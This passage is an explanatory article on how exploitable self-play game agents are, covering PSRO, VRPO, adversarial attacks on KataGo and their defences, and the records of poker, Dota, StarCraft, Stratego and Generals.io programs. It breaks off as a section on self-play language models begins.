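In dark Hex, player 1 can always win with a deterministic strategy, and PSRO found an equilibrium on some seeds under several settings. Dark Hex is probably the easiest of the games for PSRO, because the Q-learning networks in its pool were also deterministic.

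All three policy gradient methods regularised the policy with an entropy bonus, a reward for random play. The weight on this bonus had a large effect on exploitability. The best weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults for PPO in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Earlier papers that reported poor results for PPO may have used too little regularisation.

### What defenders of the other methods can answer

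Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are similar. They tested only one deep version of CFR and only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which now have dozens of published variants. Preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm keeps improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking could change in longer runs.

The search also arguably gave the policy gradient methods a better starting point. They started from an entropy weight of 0.05, which earlier work on magnetic mirror descent had found effective, while the rivals mostly started from published defaults. One of the researchers, Samuel Sokota, had introduced magnetic mirror descent. For most settings, the search tried values at most eight times larger or smaller than the starting value. R-NaD, for example, by default moves its reference policy every 50,000 steps of a schedule.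 If the schedule counts training updates, with 256 samples in each, the reference would first move after 12.8 million samples, when the run was already over. Some of the settings in the search would have moved it sooner.

Still, they published every run and invited scrutiny of the tuning. They also reran PSRO, letting it train each new policy for up to 20 times as long, but it did worse, presumably because fewer policies then fit into 10 million steps. The study is good evidence about what works on a small budget, but weaker evidence about which method would end up closest to equilibrium on a large one.

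### Less noise in the training signal

Policy gradient training needs an estimate of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same situation. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies a source of noise in the estimator that PPO normally uses. Suppose that in matching pennies player 2 chooses second, without seeing player 1's coin, and shows heads half the time. Both of player 1's actions then have an advantage of 0, but every game produces an estimate of either 1 or −1, depending on what player 2 shows. This noise tends to fade in single-agent tasks as the policy becomes less random, but it never goes away in games whose equilibrium is mixed.

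Their method, VRPO, averages over the actions that players could have chosen later instead of using the ones they did choose. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how good each situation is, and VRPO has that network estimate the payoff of every action instead. The network can look at both players' hidden information, because only training uses it. These are the exploitabilities with the default settings:

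| Game | VRPO | Best rival | Magnetic mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.079 | 0.124 | 0.139 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.092 | 0.111 | 0.115 |

VRPO's exploitability is 17% to 36% lower than the best competing method's. A best response to VRPO would win about 54% of games in abrupt dark Hex.

Fan and Farina report that VRPO improves on tuned rivals by more than 15%, but the size of the gap depends on the tuning. When they varied the regularisation weight and used each method's best value, the gap was 14% in tic-tac-toe, 9% in Hex and 3% in Liar's Dice, where it was smaller than the margin of error. The gap is between 15% and 26% if each method's best result can also come from the searches over two other settings. VRPO was also the most sensitive to weak regularisation. With a weight of 0.02, its exploitability was between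 0.23 and 0.33, worse than every rival's.

VRPO was then trained on two games that are too large for exploitability to be computed exactly, and there it picked its actions differently. The exploitability figures from the smaller games are for a policy that samples from its probabilities. In the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, where VRPO beat the previous best program, it always took its most probable action. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it raised its probabilities to the tenth power and rescaled them, which turns a 60–40 choice into 98–2. It beat the poker program Slumbot by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 19. Low exploitability in the smaller games is therefore weak evidence about how exploitable these near-deterministic players are.

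### Starting in the middle of the game

Many video games require long sequences of skilled movements before a strategic choice has any effect, and random exploration rarely produces them. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) builds this difficulty into two small card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. To choose an action, a player has to walk to a particular square on a grid. The player has just enough steps to get there, and forfeits the game otherwise. Exploitability is still easy to compute because only the player's final square matters.

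With walks of 20 steps, agents trained by ordinary self-play learned nothing useful in Goofspiel, and their exploitability stayed at about 6 points. Agents that began some or all of their training games from positions in recorded games kept improving. The recorded players knew how to walk but chose their cards and bets at random.

Starting training in the middle of a game can also teach the wrong equilibrium. In the betting game from the previous section, player 1 bets every winning hand and bluffs with a third of the losing ones, so three quarters of bets come from winning hands and player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding. If training starts just after bets from recorded games in which players bet at random, only half of the bets come from winning hands. Player 2 then learns to call every time, which a real opponent can exploit by never bluffing.

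Lanier and colleagues saw little of this bias in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. In a game they designed to provoke it, agents that always started from recorded positions had an exploitability above 0.7, even without any walking. Their remedy was to start half of the games from the beginning and tell the network which kind of start each game had, so that it could learn a separate policy for real games.

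### When only an exploiter is available

Nobody can list the information sets of a fighting game. In his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, Ding (2026) reports a study of Street Fighter II that first appeared in Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), *FightLadder*. The researchers trained agents with five methods, rated them by having them play each other and the game's built-in opponents, and froze the top-rated agent from each method. They then trained PPO exploiters against the frozen agents. Left and right are the two starting sides:

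| Method | Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| League, modelled on AlphaStar's | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Independent PPO learners | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learners at different speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |

On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points above the independent learner, which implies that it would win 97% of their games. Yet exploiters beat the two agents about equally often. On the right side, the league agent was, if anything, slightly easier to exploit. The league agent had also trained for about 14 times as many steps as the independent learner. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

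These win rates are only lower bounds on exploitability, but a 94% win rate leaves little doubt that the agent is exploitable. Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Ding also tested six simpler video games. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner, which works against opponents that never learn to go there. An exploiter beat even the best self-play agent by about 99 points, but lost by 90 to Nash-DQN, a method that solves for an equilibrium at each step using learned payoffs.

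Ding takes this as a sign that Nash-DQN is hard to exploit. But a best response in a symmetric game averages at least 0, since copying the opponent's strategy would average 0. An exploiter that loses by 90 points is far from a best response, so its failure is weak evidence that the agent has no weaknesses. When Ding trained exploiters for five times as long in five of the games, they still failed to exploit Nash-DQN in four but succeeded in Double Dunk, a basketball game.

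### Closely matched, but not equally exploitable

ByteRL, a program for collectible card games, beat a top-ten Hearthstone player from China. But *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024) found it highly exploitable in Legends of Code and Magic, a simpler card game designed for AI competitions. When *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) repeated the attack, the exploiter won 90.1% of games, almost exactly the original rate.

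Rubin then attacked a program that adds search to a network trained by imitation. On each turn, the program samples possible opponent hands, simulates its own plans and the opponent's replies, and picks the plan with the best average outcome. The program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two looked equally strong. But the exploiter won only 61.9% of its games against the searching program, 28 percentage points less than against ByteRL.

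The true difference may be smaller. The searching program knew its opponent's deck during the attacks but not in those matches, and with that knowledge it beats ByteRL 59.6% of the time. Rubin also ran only one attack per program, and search might make a program harder to train against without removing its weaknesses. The exploiter won more often, 69.3% of the time, when the program sampled 64 hands instead of 16, but we can't tell from single runs whether the increase is real.

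An agent can do well in head-to-head matches and still be highly exploitable, because a match measures its policy against one opponent, while exploitability measures it against the opponent that does best against it. For example, suppose an agent always loses to one strange opening but wins 60% of its other games. If ordinary opponents play that opening once in 1,000 games, the agent will win 59.9% of its games against them, but none against an exploiter who always plays it. An equilibrium strategy may also win less from weak opponents than an exploitable strategy does.

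Low exploitability limits how badly a policy can do in matches, but a good match record, however many games it covers, does not limit how exploitable the policy could be.

Head-to-head results and exploitability still ranked the algorithms in much the same way in the five games that Rudolph and colleagues studied. Exploitability varied widely in those games, from policies close to equilibrium to policies that lost almost every game to a best response. In Street Fighter, every agent was highly exploitable, so a higher rating meant only that an agent was better at beating the other agents.

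## Why could superhuman Go programs still be beaten?

Go ought to suit self-play better than most games. Players take turns placing stones on a board that both can see, so a perfect policy would not need randomness to avoid being exploited. But Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute such a policy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues assumed that every program has weaknesses and tested how hard they are to find in one that far outplays people (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023; first released in 2022).

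Wang and colleagues targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". It learns by playing itself, training the network to imitate the results of the search and to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

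### Training an attacker

The attackers were exploiters with what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo itself stayed frozen. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. The training method was close to KataGo's own, with three changes:

- The attacker played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
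- When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and more search as its win rate rose. Without this, an attacker that began with random play would have lost almost every game.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, it got no points for a large territory that still contained a few stray enemy stones. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

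They then trained a second attacker against the version with the new rule. This took 2,223 days of work on a single V100 graphics chip, or about 14% of KataGo's training. It also beat the original KataGo, without using the passing trick:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

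If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker plays each colour equally often, the attacker's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

*Approximate exploitability*, by Timbers and others, had used a similar method on a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. According to Wang and colleagues, that attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, so it is less certain that this attack beat a superhuman player.

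### The ring

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture, when it is too late to recover from losing so many stones.

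The attacker loses to amateurs at ordinary Go, so it beats KataGo by exploiting one specific mistake KataGo makes, not by being the stronger player. The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the spinning-top picture well, since cycles should be rare at KataGo's level.

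### Would a real opponent play like this?

One reasonable objection is that nobody meets such opponents. The attacker had a private copy of KataGo and a lot of computing power, and its strategy would make no sense against any other opponent. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. The objection is strongest against the passing attack, which depends on scoring rules designed for computers, although KataGo had trained under those rules.

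The objection is right if the question is how often KataGo beats ordinary opponents. But an equilibrium strategy has to be secure against every legal strategy, including ugly ones, and the attackers' strategies were legal because they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The computing budget was also needed only to find the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

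The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against them, and the attacker was still searching ahead as if it faced KataGo. People adapted better, and have used the ring to beat both of these programs, as well as Sai and FineArt, a program outsiders can't inspect.

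### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 chip-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still using a ring.

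Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others.

KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions that players found online, adding more until these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of starting positions. Against the December 2023 network, a new ring attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker, which didn't use a ring, won 91% at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developers added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

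Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With a little search, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers in the great majority of games. But the ninth and last attacker won 42% of games against it when the defender used 65,536 visits. A new attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, was trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation. It won 81% of games when the final defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096.

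Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. A ring attacker beat the program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

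All three defences made attacks harder, and stopping any one fixed attacker took little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. That is possible, but KataGo's safety would then depend on how much computation an attacker could use.

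### Why the mistake survives

The simplest explanation is that self-play rarely produces the strange positions that the attack requires. Building them is bad play against a competent opponent, so a copy of KataGo rarely does it, and KataGo gets little practice in answering them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way discourages exploration.

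That explains how the weakness arose but not why it came back after KataGo had trained on many rings. The rings in the various attacks look much the same to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. But changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it was enough to make the networks repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position with a ring and on one that differed by a single stone and had no ring. The activity differed mainly in a few channels of one layer, and training on attack positions changed those channels in a similar way. The training therefore seems to have changed how the network processes rings without teaching it a rule that covers all of them.

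KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer experiment is good evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, and the transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

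Their experiment changed the network and kept the training method, so self-play and deep learning in general both remain likely causes. Separating the two would require keeping the network and changing the training method. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, but have not tried either on Go. I would not expect a pool of opponents to be enough by itself, given how easily exploiters beat the league agent in Street Fighter.

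Search should in principle correct a network's mistakes, and with unlimited search KataGo would play perfectly. But the search relies on the same network to choose and evaluate continuations. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that capture it. This would explain why increasing search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

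### KataGo in 2026, and a match with a handicap

KataGo has changed since these attacks. According to the release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, its networks are still improving through public training, and the developers have since released their own transformer network. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But earlier KataGo networks could still be beaten by such attacks after they grew stronger, as could the transformer-based program that Tseng and colleagues built. Finding out whether the new network still has the weakness would require training attackers against it.

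In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, which might look like another case of a person exploiting it. It was a handicap match. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, describes the whole series as a best-of-three with two handicap stones for Shin, and Chinese reports on the individual games agree:

| Game | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
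| 17 July | Two stones for Shin | KataGo won |
| 19 July | Two stones for Shin | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Two stones for Shin | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The time limits favoured Shin too. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. The same report values the two stones at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the third game, with a 99% chance of winning.

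A loss from a start this lopsided isn't evidence that a program is exploitable, because even a perfect player would lose to someone who gave back fewer points than the handicap was worth. By the figures above, Shin gave back about 12 points in the second game and 7 in the third. KataGo therefore outplayed Shin in both games, but not by enough to overcome the handicap. Together with KataGo's win in the first game, this suggests that KataGo is roughly two stones stronger under these time limits, although three games are too few to measure the gap precisely.

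Shin's strategy fits this reading. In the second game, Shin opened with a long standard sequence that filled part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, Shin avoided fights and secured territory, which is a good way to protect a lead but would not create one from an even start. Equilibrium play also doesn't require skill at overcoming a handicap. If every move loses against a perfect opponent, an equilibrium player has no reason to prefer the one most likely to confuse a human. Pelrine's games, by contrast, are evidence of exploitability because KataGo started nine stones ahead and lost.

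## How did poker, Stratego and video-game agents fare after release?

An equilibrium policy can lose several games in a row. It guarantees only that no opponent will average more than the value of the game in the long run, which is an even score if the players alternate seats. A match is therefore evidence that a policy is exploitable only if an opponent scores above that level over enough games to rule out luck.

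Twenty games are usually too few to show that an opponent has found a weakness in an agent. A player with an even chance in each game wins 14 or more of them 5.8% of the time, so an opponent needs 15 wins to meet the usual 5% standard. Someone who has found a weakness that raises their chance of winning to 60% will win that many only about one time in eight. Over 500 games, the same player would almost certainly meet the 5% standard.

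If no opponent scores above the game's value against a policy, the policy may be close to equilibrium, or nobody may have looked hard for a weakness. Poker is the best example of how much match results and exploitability can differ.

### Poker

In two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, researchers can measure a strategy's exploitability without relying on matches. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy for the full game, without grouping different hands together, and calculated its exact exploitability. A best response would win just under 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand against it, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds.

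They based this target on how much poker a person could play in a lifetime. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years comes to about 61 million hands. Luck still shifts the average over that many hands by about a thousandth of a big blind, so even a perfect opponent might never be sure of having an edge.

The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. It used the version of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero, and Bowling and colleagues kept the last policy instead of the average. No theorem justified that choice, but they didn't need one here because they could measure how exploitable the policy was.

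In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which makes the game far too large for this calculation. Until about 2017, the leading programs solved a simplified game with grouped hands and a few bet sizes, then used that solution in the real one. Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with an attack called local best response. It needs the program's action probabilities but no training:

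1. After every action by the program, update the probability of each hand it could hold, using Bayes' rule.
2. For each available action, calculate the average payoff if both players only check or call from then on.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and the attacker can check or bet 1. If the attacker checks, it wins the pot 55% of the time, for an average of 0.55 chips. If it bets, the program folds 40% of the time and the attacker wins 1 chip. The other 60% of the time the program calls, and the attacker is equally likely to win 2 chips or lose 1, for an average of 0.5. Betting is therefore worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 chips, so the attacker bets.

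Leading programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the 2016 version of Slumbot, lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to local best response, four times as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. VRPO beat Slumbot in a match by 0.033 big blinds per hand.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that, unlike the earlier ones, solves the next part of the game afresh at every decision and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand will be worth after that. The local best response attack lost more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand to DeepStack. This shows that DeepStack lacks the earlier programs' glaring weaknesses, though a better attack might still have beaten it.

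In late 2016, 33 professional players played 44,852 hands against DeepStack and lost an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Only 11 completed the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for. Prizes went only to the top three, so players who had fallen behind had reason to gamble or give up.

Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, faced more determined opponents in January 2017. Four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands against it and divided $200,000 according to their results. They met in the evenings to compare notes on its weaknesses, but Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Its policy changed during the match, however. Each night, its developers' computers worked out better responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used and Libratus had handled only approximately. The match therefore tested whether the professionals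 could find weaknesses faster than the computers could repair them.

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus won at six-player no-limit hold'em, where even an exact equilibrium strategy would not guarantee that a player breaks even. The Decoder describes it as able to beat five players simultaneously, meaning that it made money on average at a table with five people, not that it beat all five in every session. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, who shared $50,000 based on their results, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost.

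Pluribus learned its basic strategy by self-play with a version of CFR and improved it by searching during play. Its success is evidence that this method works in practice in six-player poker, but not that it reaches an equilibrium, since nobody measured what each player could have gained by deviating.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft

In August 2017, OpenAI presented a program for one-on-one games of Dota 2. It beat leading professionals, but other players soon found ways to win. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers that fight for each side into a long chase around the map, which the program could not handle.

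Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a team of five. Straka and colleagues note that it trained against past versions as well as its current self, and received hand-designed rewards during games. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, under rules that allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

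Only 29 teams won any games, 42 in total, but one team won ten in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would do that about once in 1,000 attempts. The streak suggests that this team had a better than even chance, which no team should have on average against an equilibrium policy. The 99.4% figure doesn't show this because it mostly measures how OpenAI Five did against teams that played only a few games.

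AlphaStar's first opponents had less chance to learn, because DeepMind used a different agent in each of its ten games against two professionals in late 2018. AlphaStar won all ten. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won a live game in January 2019 against a new version that had to move its own view of the map, as people do. MaNa repeatedly flew a few units into AlphaStar's base and out again, and AlphaStar kept turning its army around to defend instead of attacking. This single game shows a weakness in that version, but not how often MaNa could have exploited it.

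AlphaStar's final networks played 30 ranked games with each of the game's three races. Their accounts were anonymous, but their ratings still suggest that AlphaStar was exploitable. It ranked above 99.8% of players, and the rating system predicts that the players ranked higher would win more than half of their games against it. When both players use the same race, StarCraft is essentially symmetric, so no one can expect to win more than half of their games against an equilibrium strategy.

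### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Poker programs like DeepStack track every hand a player could hold, but Stratego has too many arrangements to track this way.

DeepNash, which learned with R-NaD over about 5.5 billion self-play games, avoided the problem by not searching during play. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. It won 42 of the 50 games that counted.

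*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* gives reasons to discount that record. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and only 25 people appear in its final 2022 ranking. The remaining players also thought they were playing a person. This criticism comes from the developers of a rival program, but later results support it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

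Nobody has solved Stratego in the sense that Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em, despite the title of Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*. Nobody can compute DeepNash's exploitability, and the losses in 2023 suggest that it was not small.

The rival program, Ataraxos, also learns from scratch by self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training begins with strong regularisation and large policy updates, then reduces both together, in line with the theory for small games. It took about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000 in computation at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

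Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move:

1. A third network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples many possible boards from it.
2. For each candidate move, it simulates up to 40 moves of play on these boards, with its own move network playing both sides, and averages the network's estimates of who is winning.
3. It shifts its policy towards the moves with the best averages and draws a move at random from the result.

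Step 3 is a single update of magnetic mirror descent, with a step size of $\eta=50$ and a penalty weight of $\alpha=0.002$. The update pulls the result towards both the move network's policy and a reference policy. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and both policies give two moves equal probability. Ataraxos plays the better-looking move 71% of the time if it looks better by 0.02, and 99% of the time if it looks better by 0.1.

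Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 when its choices were pulled towards the move network's policy. Without that pull, search lowered the rating to 1,733. An apparent advantage of 0.02 would then be enough to make the program choose a move almost every time. The developers explain that the search overfits to quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

Even with the pull, the search assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would. If an opponent plays very differently, both the guesses about hidden pieces and the simulated games could be misleading. The developers tried to make the guessing network more robust to unfamiliar play but did not prove a limit on how much an opponent could gain this way.

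### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and held the top ranking for over 600 weeks. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks and won 1, drew 4 and lost 15, a score of 15% if a draw counts as half a win. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw.

*Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the archive of the games by the program's developers, AtaraxosAI, reports that Vincent de Boer thought the program had a large handicap because Niemeijer could adapt and knew that the program could not. De Boer is a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash.

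Even if Niemeijer's win and all four draws came in the last ten games, he would have scored only 30% in them. He may have learned something about Ataraxos, but he was far from scoring above 50%, which would show that it is exploitable. But Stratego is so complicated that 20 games give one person little time to find a weakness in Ataraxos's play, let alone practise exploiting it.

Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. It faced more styles of play there, but the games were spread over many players in three days, so nobody had long to study it.

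The developers tested the same approach for longer in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per player. Three leading players each played 50 games against the network without search, and Niemeijer then played another 50 against the version with search:

| Opponent | Version | Program's wins | Losses | Draws | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | Network only | 29 | 17 | 4 | 38% |
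| Sébastien Crot | Network only | 36 | 12 | 2 | 26% |
| Pim Niemeijer | Network only | 26 | 21 | 3 | 45% |
| Pim Niemeijer | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 | 33% |

Niemeijer scored 45% in the 50 games of his first series, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It's therefore possible that he would beat the network slightly more than half the time in the long run.

By the second series, he had already seen 50 of the program's starting arrangements, and the version with search drew its arrangements from the same network. His score still fell. Practice may have helped him, but not enough to make up for the strength the program gained from search.

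### Generals.io

The largest test of a frozen policy against individual opponents was on Generals.io, where Straka and colleagues entered one network in the public two-player rankings from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) against 173 accounts. It had the same view of the game as a human player and the same limit of one move every half second.

Generals.io is symmetric too, so an opponent who won more than half of their games on average would show that the network is exploitable. None of the 24 opponents who played it at least ten times did so, and the most successful won 9 of 21 games.

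The two highest-rated human players are the most informative opponents, because they kept coming back. Their results don't show any clear improvement with practice:

| Player | Won during the two months | Won afterwards, to 20 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 65 of 249 (26%) | 2 of 7 | 67 of 256 (26%) |
| shimatetsu | 17 of 42 (40%) | 1 of 8 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The later games are too few to show a trend by themselves. Mithraaaa's total is more informative, because a player who had found a reliable way to win early on would have had many chances to repeat it, and Mithraaaa scored 26% over 256 games, far below even. Comparing the first and last weeks of the two months would be a better test of learning, and anyone could do this because the replays are public.

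Straka and colleagues also used the games against people to predict how the network would do against stronger players. They estimate that it would win 68% of games against someone rated 109, shimatetsu's peak during the test, and half against someone rated 132. But this calculation reduces strength to a single number, so it can't predict results against an opponent like the attacker that beat KataGo.

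Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, describes an earlier Generals.io agent that first imitated people and then trained against frozen copies of itself. It always ended up gathering an army and attacking. This strategy was enough to reach the top 100, but players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat it.

Straka also reports that other people have since built on the published simulator and agent, and that the agent had dropped to second place by the time of writing. The lower ranking doesn't show that the new leader beats it head to head. If another program does win well over half its games against the agent, that would be evidence that the agent is exploitable, which the games against humans did not provide.

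### How hard each opponent could look

These tests gave opponents very different opportunities to find and reuse a weakness:

| Program | Opponents | Games | Reward for winning | Chance to study the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | 4 professionals | 120,000 hands | Share of $200,000 | 20 days, but it changed overnight |
| Pluribus | Professionals, five at a time | 10,000 hands | Share of $50,000 | 12 days, with changing opponents at the table |
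| OpenAI Five | 3,193 teams | 7,257 | Public leaderboard | A few days |
| AlphaStar | Ranked players | 90 | Ranking points | Little, as its accounts were anonymous |
| DeepNash | Gravon players | 50 | Ranking points | Little, as they didn't know it was a program |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 20 | $100 per win | Three weeks |
| Generals.io agent | Mithraaaa | 256 | Ranking points | Over five months |

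Luck affects the result of a poker hand more than that of a Stratego game, so a hand provides much less information and the numbers of games are not directly comparable. Libratus's match had the best combination of money, expertise and time, but its nightly changes make the match less useful for judging a fixed policy. Ataraxos faced the strongest single opponent by the standards of its game, and the Generals.io agent faced the most persistent one.

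Researchers found KataGo's ring weakness by training an agent to exploit it, which none of these opponents could do during the match. Researchers could try the same with Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent, since the developers of both have published their code.

Training an attacker against Ataraxos with its full search would take a lot of computation. Ataraxos's training games lasted about 1,300 moves on average, counting both players. It needs 1.26 seconds on a high-end graphics chip for each of its own moves, or about 13 minutes per game, so a million training games would take one chip about 25 years. An attacker would probably have to start against the network without search, which takes about 0.004 seconds per move, and add search gradually, as the attack on KataGo did.

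## Do language models trained by self-play reach a Nash policy?

In Stratego and Generals.io, the rules determine who has won. Developers have also used self-play to train language models on tasks without such rules, such as summarising a text or answering a question. Two copies of a model respond to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better response. The judge can be a person but is usually another model that predicts which response people would prefer.

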